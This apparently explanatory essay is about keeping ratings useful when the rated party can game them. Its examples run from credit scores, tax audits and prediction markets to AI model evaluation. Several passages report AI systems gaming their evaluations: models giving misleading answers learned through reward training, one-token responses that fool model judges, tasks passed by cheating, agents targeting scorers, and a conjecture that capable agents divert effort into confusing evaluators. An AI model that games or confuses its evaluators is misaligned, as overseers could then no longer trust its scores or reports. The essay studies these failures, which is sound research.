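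*MechELK* (2026) goes further than probing by searching for internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, testing whether they influence the model's behaviour or only correlate with the answer, and then strengthening them to bring the knowledge out, without retraining the model. The preprint claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases in which the model's output was wrong or evasive. Calculating that figure required knowing which outputs were wrong.

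Wen and colleagues' experiment gives a reason for caution. They tested a type of probe that had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%, at detecting deliberately flawed programs from a model that researchers had trained to write them. On models that had learned to give misleading answers through training by reward, it did little better than guessing. The critics' objections to that training don't account for the failure, but they make it less clear what the probe should have found. A model that never had enough of the story to work out the answer may have had no hidden knowledge to detect.

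Probes also face the problem of the two reporters. If developers train a probe on statements that people can check, it may learn to detect whether a statement is true or whether a person would think it is true, since both fit the examples.

To make what a system knows part of its reward, developers would have to train it on a probe's readings. Even if the probe were good, the system could then raise its score by changing its internal calculations until the probe misread them. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* suggests that arranging one's internals to mislead is quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively. That may be true of a system that has to plan the change, but training by reward can produce it without any planning. Developers could avoid this by using the probe only to check finished systems, like Ngo's type two measurements, but then what the system knows would not be part of its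 reward.

### Whether a model learns to do what was asked by default

Optimists think these difficulties may rarely arise, because the intended behaviour is also the most natural thing to learn. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user wanted. The teacher then only has to indicate which concept it means, and a few flawed examples may be enough for that.

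Harris and colleagues connect this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler patterns first. If a model already has the concept of an honest answer, "answer honestly" is a short rule, while "answer honestly except where the raters make mistakes" needs a list of exceptions. The model would therefore ignore scattered errors in the labels. Weak-to-strong experiments support this, since the strong models outperformed the weaker models whose labels they were trained on. Burns and colleagues also found that results improved when they first trained the strong model on unlabelled text related to the task, which presumably made the relevant concepts more prominent.

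The argument is weaker when the errors follow a simple pattern. "Agree with the user" and "say what a person would believe" are also simple rules. Christiano made the same point to Ngo about ratings. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they probably represent what people believe at least as readily as what is true, and a preference for simple rules doesn't favor one over the other.

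A model's default behavior is not always honest, either. The model that Harris and colleagues used for the sums accepted 47.4% of wrong claims before they trained it, although one-digit addition is well within the ability of a model of that size. In the political experiment, the default behavior was good, but training on slanted data undid it.

How much the default can be trusted therefore depends on whether the raters' mistakes are scattered or systematic. Mistakes about crimes that victims don't report are systematic, because everyone who relies on the police figures misses the same crimes. The police force could at least test for this by training a reporter on recorded crime and asking it how many burglaries took place in districts where interviewers were about to carry out an unusually thorough survey. A reporter that imitated someone reading the police figures would give too low a number,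 while one that translated the system's own estimate would come closer. Passing the test would rule out imitation of the figures, but a reporter could also pass by learning to predict the survey's results.

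## Whether raters can stay ahead of the parties they rate

Once a reporter has learned to predict the survey, the survey is useless as a check on that reporter. The police force would then need a new check, and perhaps another after that. This deliberate gaming of a measure is called adversarial Goodhart, and more capable AI can help either side. Economists and computer scientists have studied similar contests between banks and borrowers and between tax offices and taxpayers, and their results suggest when a rater can keep its advantage.

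### A lending threshold

Students whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. But parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game with two players. The rater publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Each person sees the rule and may pay to change what the rater observes. The rater wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything. People want to be accepted, so they pay for a change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth to them.

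Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people whose true credit score is above 600. A loan is worth £500 to any borrower, and raising the score by one point without becoming more reliable costs £10, so borrowers will pay for any increase of less than 50 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 600, everyone with a true score above 550 gets a loan. The bank can correct for this by publishing a threshold of 650, which only people with true scores above 600 will reach. A bank that knows what gaming costs can therefore stop it from changing who gets a loan.

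With the threshold at 650, a reliable borrower with a score of 610 still spends £400 to get a loan that the bank always wanted to make. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that the threat of gaming alone imposes this expense on people the rater could easily have identified as qualified.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a similar shift works for a whole class of costs, roughly those where each state has a value and the cost of changing state is the difference between the two values. For these costs, the rater can quickly find a nearly optimal threshold from examples. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, even if the rater already knows the right decision for every person. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore considers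 the weaker target of a locally optimal rule. Hardness of this kind concerns the worst cases, so a rater may still find good rules for ordinary ones. On real spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimate of their costs was only roughly right.

Gaming becomes a bigger problem as it gets cheaper. If an AI tool cut the price to £1 a point, borrowers could buy almost 500 points, and the bank would need a threshold of 1,100. If the scale stops at 1,000, even the strictest threshold would admit everyone above 500. The bank also has a problem if some borrowers can game their scores more cheaply than others.

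| Published threshold | True scores that get a loan if a point costs £10 | True scores that get a loan if a point costs £5 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Above 550 | Above 500 |
| 650 | Above 600 | Above 550 |
| 700 | Above 650 | Above 600 |

No threshold is right for both groups. With a cutoff of 650, the bank lends to poor risks who are good at gaming the score, and with a cutoff of 700, it turns away reliable borrowers who are bad at gaming it.

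### Giving a score less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this second problem. Each person has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ, and the rater sees only

x = η + mβγ.

The rater's decision is βx plus a constant, where β is the weight on the score x, and the rater wants the decision to be as close as possible to η. The parameter m stands for how much is at stake or how easy gaming is. If the rater gives the score more weight, people game it more, so it reveals less about their quality.

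Gaming makes ratings less informative only when some people are better at it than others. If everyone gamed equally well, the rater could subtract the same amount from every score and recover the true scores. So an AI tool that added the same number of points to everyone's score would waste effort but leave the ranking intact, while one that some people used better than others would mislead the rater.

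Frankel and Kartik work through a case where quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and m is 1. The table adds the average squared error implied by their formula, with the constant set so that decisions are right on average.

| How the rater sets the weight | Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses data from before anyone gamed the score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
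| Keeps updating until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A rater who trusts the old data does no better than one who ignores the score. The rater does better by updating the weight on the score as people respond to it. The weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68, which is the best weight for the data that people produce in response to it. But a slightly lower weight is better still. A small cut from 0.68 barely harms the decisions, because 0.68 is already the best weight for that data, and the cut reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

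Sticking to a lower weight is hard because once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, their data would justify 0.74. Switching to the higher weight would improve the rater's decisions once, but people would then game more. Competition makes it harder to hold the weight down, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses out to rivals that use them fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to settle at the higher weight, and suggest that a government could improve matters by intervening.

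The commitment gains little in this example, but it can gain a great deal when the worst candidates are the best at gaming the score. Frankel and Kartik describe extreme cases in which a rater who keeps updating does barely better than one who ignores the score, while one who commits in advance gets almost every decision right.

Higher stakes make the score less useful even to a rater who sets the weight perfectly. By the same formula, if m rises from 1 to 3, the best weight falls to 0.33 and the error rises to 0.56. If m is 10, the weight is 0.16 and the error is 0.77, so the score is little better than no score. In *Muddled Information*, a companion paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019) show that higher stakes reveal more about gaming ability. They add that letting more observers see people's behaviour can make it less informative to those who already see it, because people then have more reason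 to game.

The bank can use the same principle by replacing the threshold with a lottery, in which the chance of a loan rises by one percentage point for each point of score between 550 and 650. An extra point is then worth 1% of £500, or £5, which is no more than it costs either group of borrowers to gain one, so nobody games the score. The bank now sees everyone's true score but has promised not to act on it fully, so it refuses one in ten borrowers at 640, whom it would like to accept, and accepts one in ten at 560.

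All this assumes that gaming produces nothing of value and that the rater cares only about quality. An exam that leads students to learn the subject is useful even if they study only for the exam.

### A field test in Kenya

Raters more often respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret and updating them when results get worse. Secrecy is weak protection, because rules leak and people can work them out from the decisions they see, and updating can be slow. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) simulates a policymaker who pays people based on three behaviours, one of which predicts the right payment well but is easy to fake. The researchers chose the numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail.

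| Rule | Error if nobody games it | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| After 1 update | 3.3 | 626 |
| After 3 updates | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| After 1,000 updates | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| The same, with wrong estimates of what gaming costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Each update used all the data from earlier rounds. When the policymaker used only the latest round, the rule switched back and forth and never settled. The rule that anticipates gaming gets close to the best result on the first attempt. But it performs much worse than the standard rule on data from before anyone had a reason to game, so a developer who judged the rules by that data would reject the better one.

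In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe a later version of the work and what they believe is the first test of its kind on real people. They built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones, such as when they called or texted, but not what they said. Lenders in Kenya already use such records to decide who gets a small loan. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The full study had 1,557 participants.

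The researchers first recorded what people did in weeks without incentives. In other weeks they offered randomly chosen rewards for changing a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, to measure the cost of faking it. They also held focus groups to find the best tricks and told participants about them. Participants found texts easier to fake than calls, and outgoing calls and texts easier than incoming ones. A simple average was easier to fake than a measure of how much someone's calls varied in length. Gaming was about 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for someone at the 10th.

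The researchers used these costs to build "robust" rules that gave less weight to easily faked behaviour. They then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they earned a high income. On average, the robust rules classified people more accurately than standard ones. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% and of robust rules by 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

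The test shows that a rater can anticipate gaming, but it doesn't show that phone records are a good measure of income. Even when people had no incentive to cheat, twelve phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income and about 2% of the variation in intelligence test scores. Unsurprisingly, they explained 76% of the variation in overall phone activity. The estimates also describe how hard gaming was at the time. If an app could make phone calls that sounded like a friend, incoming calls would become easy to fake and the researchers would have to estimate the difficulty again. A rater can stay ahead in this way only by learning about new tricks faster than they spread.

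### Records that someone else keeps

Incoming calls are harder to fake because someone else has to make them. When the researchers paid participants for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, presumably asking their friends to call. A tax office can also rely on other people's records, since employers report wages and banks report interest.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and audited none of the others. Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party had reported, but substantial on income that people reported themselves. Because third parties report most income in Denmark, overall evasion was low. The next year the authority sent letters threatening audits to randomly chosen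 people. Like the earlier audits, the letters raised the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost no evasion to correct.

The Danish authority can detect lies about wages without outwitting taxpayers, because it compares their reports with their employers' and they can change only their own. A clever taxpayer therefore gains no more from lying about wages than a foolish one does. This protection depends on the third party's independence. A small firm that pays a worker in cash can agree with the worker to report nothing, and auditors may never find that income, so the study probably understates evasion where no honest third party exists.

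In the 2000s the English health service set a target for how long patients should wait in emergency departments. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that 90% of patients were seen within four hours according to official figures, but only 69% according to a survey of patients. To meet the target, some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or start counting earlier than the hospital does. But they had no target to meet, so the gap between the two figures was a warning that the hospitals' own count could not have given.

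A police force could protect itself in the same way by rewarding its advisory system partly for reducing the number of people hospitals treat for assault injuries. Making crimes harder to report would not lower that number. But hospital figures don't cover burglary. An independent record also makes cheating harder only as long as the rated party cannot influence it, and a clever enough system might find a way to influence where injured people seek help.

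### Leaderboards

AI developers are also rated by others. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer, and their votes determine a public ranking. No developer controls the visitors, so the site seems to have an independent record like those Danish tax inspectors use.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. The study counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

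If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be about two standard errors above the true level. This error, called regressional Goodhart, shrinks as the site collects more votes on each version. But the versions are probably not equally good, and choosing the top scorer also selects for whatever visitors like, such as a friendly tone, whether or not it makes the answers more useful. More votes would identify the most likeable version more precisely without correcting this bias.

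Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiments, training on such data could more than double a model's success on questions of the same kind. Without tampering with votes, companies could choose which results the public saw, and some could study the voters much more closely than their competitors could. Publishing every result and sharing the data equally would fix both problems fairly easily, without a more capable rater.

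### Model judges and rubrics

Developers increasingly replace human raters with *model judges*, AI models that grade other models' answers. Judges are cheap and fast enough to supply a reward signal, so they are the most direct way for better AI to improve measurement. But the rated model has a great advantage the Kenyan participants lacked, because training gives it a score for each of an enormous number of attempts. Keeping the judge's rules secret therefore does little to protect the judge.

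Some language-model judges have weaknesses that take almost no effort to exploit. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response to grade. The judges often accepted a response that was only a colon, or only a stock opening such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. In terms of strategic classification, this is like a borrower who can buy any credit score for a penny, so no cutoff score helps the lender.

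The researchers then trained a judge on about 20,000 examples of such empty responses, and it almost never accepted them. This gives the improvement view limited support. The developers could easily label the examples because anyone can see that a colon is not an answer. Wen and colleagues' raters would have had more trouble labelling a well-argued wrong answer about a long story. The repair also covers only tricks that resemble the ones in the examples, and further training can lead the model to others. The 2026 survey of reward hacking gives some reason to doubt that better reasoning alone will enable judges to solve this.

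Another approach is to give the judge a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria such as "tells the patient to seek urgent care", so that a vague answer can't win points for sounding confident. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rubrics as Rewards* that training a model on rubric scores improved its medical answers more than training it on a judge's single overall rating. But the test they used, HealthBench, also grades answers with a model judge and a rubric. Although it can show that a model has learned to meet criteria of this kind, it can't show whether the answers got better or worse in ways the criteria leave out.

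A rubric makes a judge harder to fool about each item it lists, which helps with the tricks that Zhao and colleagues found. It helps little with qualities it omits, and may even draw effort away from them, as paying teachers for test scores might draw effort away from untested skills.

### When the result depends on how to count cheating

A rater who catches every instance of cheating still has to decide how to score it. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because the result depended on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

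Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours. It solves four properly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if evaluators count the cheating as success, 40% if they count it as failure, and 57% (four out of seven) if they leave out the tasks on which it cheated. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%, so it is longer than eight hours by the first and third methods and shorter by the second, although everyone agrees on what the model did.

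The right figure depends on the question. To estimate how much useful work the model will do, a rater should probably count cheating as failure. But a rater worried about what the model could do if it pursued a harmful goal may care that it found a loophole, since that takes skill too. This second case is the exception in Frankel and Kartik's model, where a rater who wants to know about gaming ability can learn more as the stakes rise.

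In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. If those models tend to overrate work by similar models, every month's figure will be too high. This would distort the monthly figures more than the increase between them, unless the company changed the rating models between February and August. People at the company could check by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. Ideally, these raters would have no stake in the answer, as the Danish employers had none in their workers' tax bills.

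### A conjectured threshold

In these cases the rated party mostly exploits flaws in the rater's instruments without changing them. An agent could also make the evaluation itself less effective. It can do this without altering the evaluator's code, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. Wang and Huang call the first situation the *Goodhart regime* and the second the *Campbell regime*, after the social scientist Donald Campbell.

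Wang and Huang first assume that as agents become more capable, they produce longer and more complicated work, so an evaluation of a fixed size covers less of what matters even if no agent tries to weaken it. They then suppose that an agent can also spend effort on reducing the coverage further. They conjecture, but have not proved, that an agent puts all its effort into the work until it reaches a certain level of capability, and beyond that puts some into weakening the evaluation. They argue that a weak agent gains so much from extra work that it has no effort to spare, while a strong agent gains little from further work and may gain more by confusing the evaluator.

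In a hypothetical example, an agent's score grows with the square root of the effort it puts into the work. The agent can raise its score by 10% by spending 10 units of effort on making the work hard to check.

| Total effort available | Score if all of it goes into the work | Score if 10 units go into confusing the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
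| 100 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

An agent scores higher by confusing the evaluator once it has about 58 units, because the 10 units this takes are then a small enough share of its total. The example also illustrates a second conjecture, the *capability trap*, in which a more capable agent serves people worse. An agent with 55 units puts all of them into the work, but one with 60 puts in only 50, so people get less from it even though its score is higher.

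The conjecture requires the agent to gain from the confusion, but it doesn't in the model behind Wang and Huang's proved results. In that model, every quality the evaluation covers adds to the agent's reward, so hiding one would lower its score. Hiding a quality helps the agent only if the evaluator then gives more weight to the qualities it can still see, or approves work it can't assess. Raters sometimes approve such work, as Wen and colleagues' raters did with programs too convoluted to check. An evaluator that rejected anything it couldn't follow would remove the incentive, but would also reject some excellent work.

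Wang and Huang say that their first assumption is plausible but not undeniable, and that testing the conjectures requires sufficiently capable systems. Researchers could measure how much effort agents of increasing ability put into weakening their evaluation. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a test had targeted the scorer, which shows that agents can attend to how people evaluate them but does not establish a threshold.

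The assumption also keeps the evaluator fixed while the agent improves. If the raters in the example improved so that confusing them took 30 units of effort instead of 10, the threshold would rise from about 58 units to about 173. They would stay ahead as long as the effort needed to confuse them grew at least as fast as the effort available to the agents.

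## Whether prediction markets can measure long-run welfare in time to steer by it

A rater who judges a ten-year crime plan today can only judge how good it looks, whereas a bet on the plan pays according to what happens, however convincing the plan sounds. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract costs 70p, anyone who thinks the event is more than 70% likely expects to profit by buying, and anyone who thinks it less likely expects to profit by selling. The price tends to settle near the traders' combined estimate of the probability, which people can see long before the event. If traders could price the youth programme, the police force would have an estimate of its ten-year effect within weeks.

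### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes *futarchy*, a system of government that would use such prices to choose policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee the people who measure it. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. A policy would become law when the market clearly estimated that it would raise welfare.

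The measure could start from GDP, the total output of the economy. Hanson's simplest version averages the square root of each year's GDP over the indefinite future, discounting later years by a few per cent annually. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness without having to decide which policies produce them.

Hanson argues that democracies fail largely because they ignore information that somebody already has, and that betting is the best way known to collect it. Betting markets came closer than major opinion polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. At Hewlett-Packard, they beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that markets have this advantage because people who know little either stay out or lose their money and leave.

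Hanson also assumes that people can tell afterwards whether a nation did well. This is a modest assumption when comparing Sweden with Ethiopia, as he does, but a city's index may differ very little with and without one youth programme.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the city council has to decide whether to adopt the youth programme. It has defined a welfare index W, between 0 and 1, which statisticians will measure in ten years. An exchange opens two markets. In the "adopt" market, people trade a contract that pays £W. If the council rejects the programme, the exchange cancels every trade in that market and returns the money. The "reject" market works the same way, except that the exchange cancels its trades if the council adopts the programme.

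A trader in the adopt market only has to think about futures in which the programme goes ahead, because in all others she gets her money back. If she expects an index of 0.65 in those futures, she will buy at any price below 65p. The decision then goes as follows:

1. The price settles at 62p in the adopt market and 58p in the reject market.
2. The council checks that the difference is clear. One rule that Hanson suggests is that it must be at least twice the gap between buying and selling prices in each of two consecutive weeks.
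3. The council adopts the programme, and the exchange refunds everyone in the reject market.
4. Ten years later the statisticians measure W at 0.66. Buyers who paid 62p receive 66p, and the people who sold to them lose 4p.

The exchange takes no risk, because for every £1 it receives, it can issue four contracts that together always pay exactly £1. One contract pays £W and another pays £(1 − W) if the council adopts the programme, and the other two pay the same amounts if the council rejects it.

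The council can check the 62p price against the result, but not the 58p price, because nobody sees what the city would have been like without the programme. Traders can lose money only for being wrong about the policy a government chooses, yet the council relied on the difference between the two prices.

### Prices that are right about the future and wrong about the policy

Suppose welfare will be 80 in a boom and 40 in a slump, and a harmful policy would lower it by 5 points in either case. Ministers can tell which is coming, but traders can't, and ministers will adopt the policy only in a boom. A trader in the adopt market knows that her contract will count only in a boom, so she values it at 80 − 5 = 75. A trader in the reject market knows that his will count only in a slump, so he values it at 40. Both prices are accurate predictions, but the adopt price is 35 points higher even though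 the policy is harmful.

Statisticians distinguish the probability of an outcome given that something happens from its probability if someone makes it happen. Contracts with refunds estimate the first, but a council needs the second. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, argued that confusing the two could lead a society governed by futarchy to a wrong decision. Doctors confused them when they prescribed the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats.

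Hanson's paper already discussed this bias, which arises when decision-makers know something that traders don't. He suggested that informed insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, or that prices determine the decision within a short period announced in advance. The table applies this to the example.

| Who decides | What traders know | Price if adopted | Price if rejected | Prices favour |
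|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers who know what is coming | Nothing about the economy | 75 | 40 | Adopting |
| The prices | Nothing about the economy | 55 | 60 | Rejecting |
| The prices | A boom is coming | 75 | 80 | Rejecting |
| The prices | A slump is coming | 35 | 40 | Rejecting |

Once nobody uses private knowledge to decide, the policy's 5-point loss appears in every row. Hanson also thinks large errors are uncommon. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Decision Selection Bias*, he works through the example of a company that keeps a chief executive it should dismiss, and he says he chose the numbers to make the bias as bad as possible.

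The same post suggests that a government should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. In the boom and slump example this does little by itself, because most rejections would still happen in slumps and the reject price would rise only from 40 to about 42. A reader of the post asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random draw, and in this example they would. A contract that counts only when the draw blocks the policy is worth 80, because the draw blocks it only in booms, and comparing 80 with 75 shows that the policy does harm. But the exchange would cancel more than 95% of the trades in such a contract, so few people would do much research before buying one.

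### The argument over two coins

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that letting the prices decide doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bent coin lands heads, and the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of heads. The contract would be worth 40 cents. But if the seller will scan the coin before the toss and refund the buyer unless heads is the likelier side, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the sale stands only for the 60% coin. Dynomight thinks that a market that cancels trades whenever the price ends too low acts like a less reliable scanner. Each trader expects other people to find out whether the policy is bad, so she bids more than she thinks it is worth.

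The bias can also rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and nobody knows which, but there is a 59% chance that it is heads. When trading ends, the organisers toss the coin with the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other one. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader may pay more for B in the hope that somebody will discover which side it lands on before trading ends. If it is heads, she wins her bet, and if it is tails, B's price falls and she gets her money back.

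A reader replied that the refund protects her only while somebody else is checking. If uninformed traders bid B into first place, the organisers flip it, and the traders have overpaid for a 59% chance. So nobody should bid an option into the lead unless they believe it belongs there.

Another blogger, Bolton Bailey, then ran a version of the two-coin market and revealed the truth about B a day before trading ended. Until then, traders had bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. By the close, the prices were correct. Dynomight answered with a harder version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes without warning and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal the truth. If traders expect B to stay in front, its fair price before the truth comes out is about 74 cents. A stays at 60 cents, so a market that closes before then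 picks the worse coin. The mistake costs one cent per contract in this example, but by the same calculation B would stay ahead even if its chance of heads were as low as about 43%, and the mistake would then cost 17 cents.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before somebody decides. His solution is to hold the market just before the decision. If the time of the decision is uncertain, the organisers can hold a market just before each possible time, with three options: A, B, or wait. The city council could do much the same by running its markets after the results of a pilot project arrive and deciding as soon as the markets close. Some information will always arrive between the trading and the decision, but over a few days it would usually be too little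 to matter much.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can make traders always bid what they believe. If the exchange cancels a bet whenever the final price is too low, a trader's beliefs about those cases cannot affect what she earns, so her bid can't reveal them. The proof does limited damage to futarchy, which has a second market for the cases that the first one cancels, and the council only needs to rank its options correctly, not know their exact values. But the coin example shows that the ranking can be wrong too. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, and would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to regard with suspicion. That seems right for markets used only for advice. For a market that decides at a fixed moment, with no private information on the other side, Hanson's argument is stronger.

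### Fifty years of interest

A trader who is right about the youth programme has to wait ten years for her money, and the wait for other policies is much longer. At 4% interest, £1 paid in 50 years is worth only about 14p today. Even over ten years, interest can exceed the profit from a good bet. Suppose a trader can buy the adopt contract for 62p and correctly expects it to pay 65p. In a savings account at 4%, her 62p would grow to about 92p over the same ten years. She will leave the money in the bank, and the contract's price will stay too low.

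Hanson proposes that traders bet with assets that grow in value, such as shares in a stock index fund or inflation-linked government bonds. The contract would then pay W shares instead of £W. The trader gives up 0.62 of a share and expects 0.65 back, and the shares grow while she waits, so she no longer loses by betting.

This removes the penalty for waiting, but the reward is still small. She gains about 5% in total. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.5% a year more than she would earn by holding the fund, and over 50 years about 0.1%. A large trader might find this worthwhile, but it would not pay for much research into the lives of thirteen-year-olds. She could sell earlier if the price rose to 65p, as investors in ordinary companies do when others come to agree with them. But then her profit depends on what the next buyer believes, and if everyone plans to sell early, the final result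 may have little influence on the price.

If welfare is averaged over the indefinite future, bets on it can also never be fully paid out. Hanson suggests measuring welfare for 20 years, then adding the value given by the official definition in force at that time. Alternatively, each year's total could combine that year's welfare with the next year's official total. Either method would settle bets sooner, much as a surrogate index replaces a late outcome with an early one, but would also make today's prices depend on what future politicians decide to count as welfare.

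A bet on a policy that might destroy civilisation can pay out only if civilisation survives, so the market price does not reflect the worst outcome. Hanson suggests estimating afterwards how likely destruction had been and including that estimate in the measure of welfare. A panel of experts, rather than the traders, would then have to judge the hardest part of the question.

### Pushing the price

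If market prices decided policy, people would try to manipulate them. A camera contractor might buy thousands of adopt contracts to win approval for a camera scheme. Hanson argues that other traders would profit from selling to the contractor. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a market in which one person wants to move the price to a level that other traders don't know exactly. The traders allow for the level they expect him to want, so that expected level doesn't affect the price. Greater uncertainty about his target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the profits of people who trade on information. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, compares manipulators to *noise traders*, who trade for reasons unrelated to a contract's value and whose losses attract people who do research. According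 to the post, two laboratory studies confirmed the prediction.

The model assumes that other traders know a manipulator may be present and have enough money to resist him. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested manipulation in working markets. They used Manifold, where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Its prices are fairly accurate, in that events priced at around 40% have happened about 40% of the time. In each of 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5, or left it alone, and then tracked it.

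| Time since the trades | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Other traders reversed only a quarter of the change in the first week and less than half in two months. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this partly to learning. A trader who sees a price of 55% may infer that someone knows something she doesn't and raise her own estimate.

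In the council's markets, the adopt price was 62p and the reject price was 58p, so the programme led by 4 points. If an opponent lowered the adopt price by 5p and raised the reject price by 5p, the programme would be 6 points behind. If the prices then recovered as they did on Manifold, it would still be about 3.5 points behind after a week and about 1.5 points behind after 60 days, so Hanson's two-week rule would not protect the council.

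These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. A market that decided how a city spent millions would attract more attention. In a week, traders undid 33% of the change in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the others. Having another estimate to compare with also seemed to help. Traders undid 47% of the change where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere, though that difference could be chance. Still, the effect did not disappear in any group they examined. They later repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, spending $15.72 per trade on average. Prices again partly recovered, but markets pushed up stayed above markets pushed down.

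Both results can be right. Hanson and Oprea assume that traders suspect manipulation, whereas Manifold users had no reason to think that anyone was betting at random. If a government set policy by market prices, everyone would suspect manipulation. But neither study examined a weakness of long-run markets, which is that a market on welfare in 50 years must wait that long for a result to correct its price. In horse racing, the result sets the price when the race ends, and an earlier experiment at racetracks found that the effect of false bets vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would stay open for many years because other platforms have few of them, though they noted that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

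### Acting on the number that settles the bets

Traders make money by predicting the index, whether or not it measures what people care about. Suppose the council's index counts recorded crime, and somebody proposes making crimes harder to report. Good traders will see that recorded crime would fall, so they will bid up the adopt contract and the proposal will pass.

Hanson acknowledges that speculators would favour policies that increase the error in the measure just as readily as those that increase welfare. He replies that every institution that learns from crude measures has this problem, and that companies manage it well enough when they pay executives and sales staff. That is a fair reply to anyone who would use GDP statistics to choose policies in the ordinary way, but it is weaker if the search for policies becomes much more thorough. Hanson would let anyone who pays a fee propose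 a policy and would pay a reward for each one that passes, so people with capable AI systems could submit whatever scored best.

Hanson also considers the objection that easily measured goods would crowd out others, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers. Teachers dislike risk and choose how hard to work on each task, so paying them according to a noisy measure is costly, whereas traders only make estimates, and noise that averages out doesn't change what a contract is worth to them. Representatives could therefore include vague and hard-to-measure things in the index. Hanson suggests that several independent commissions could rank the beauty and comfort of city centres around the world, and that the index could use the median ranking.

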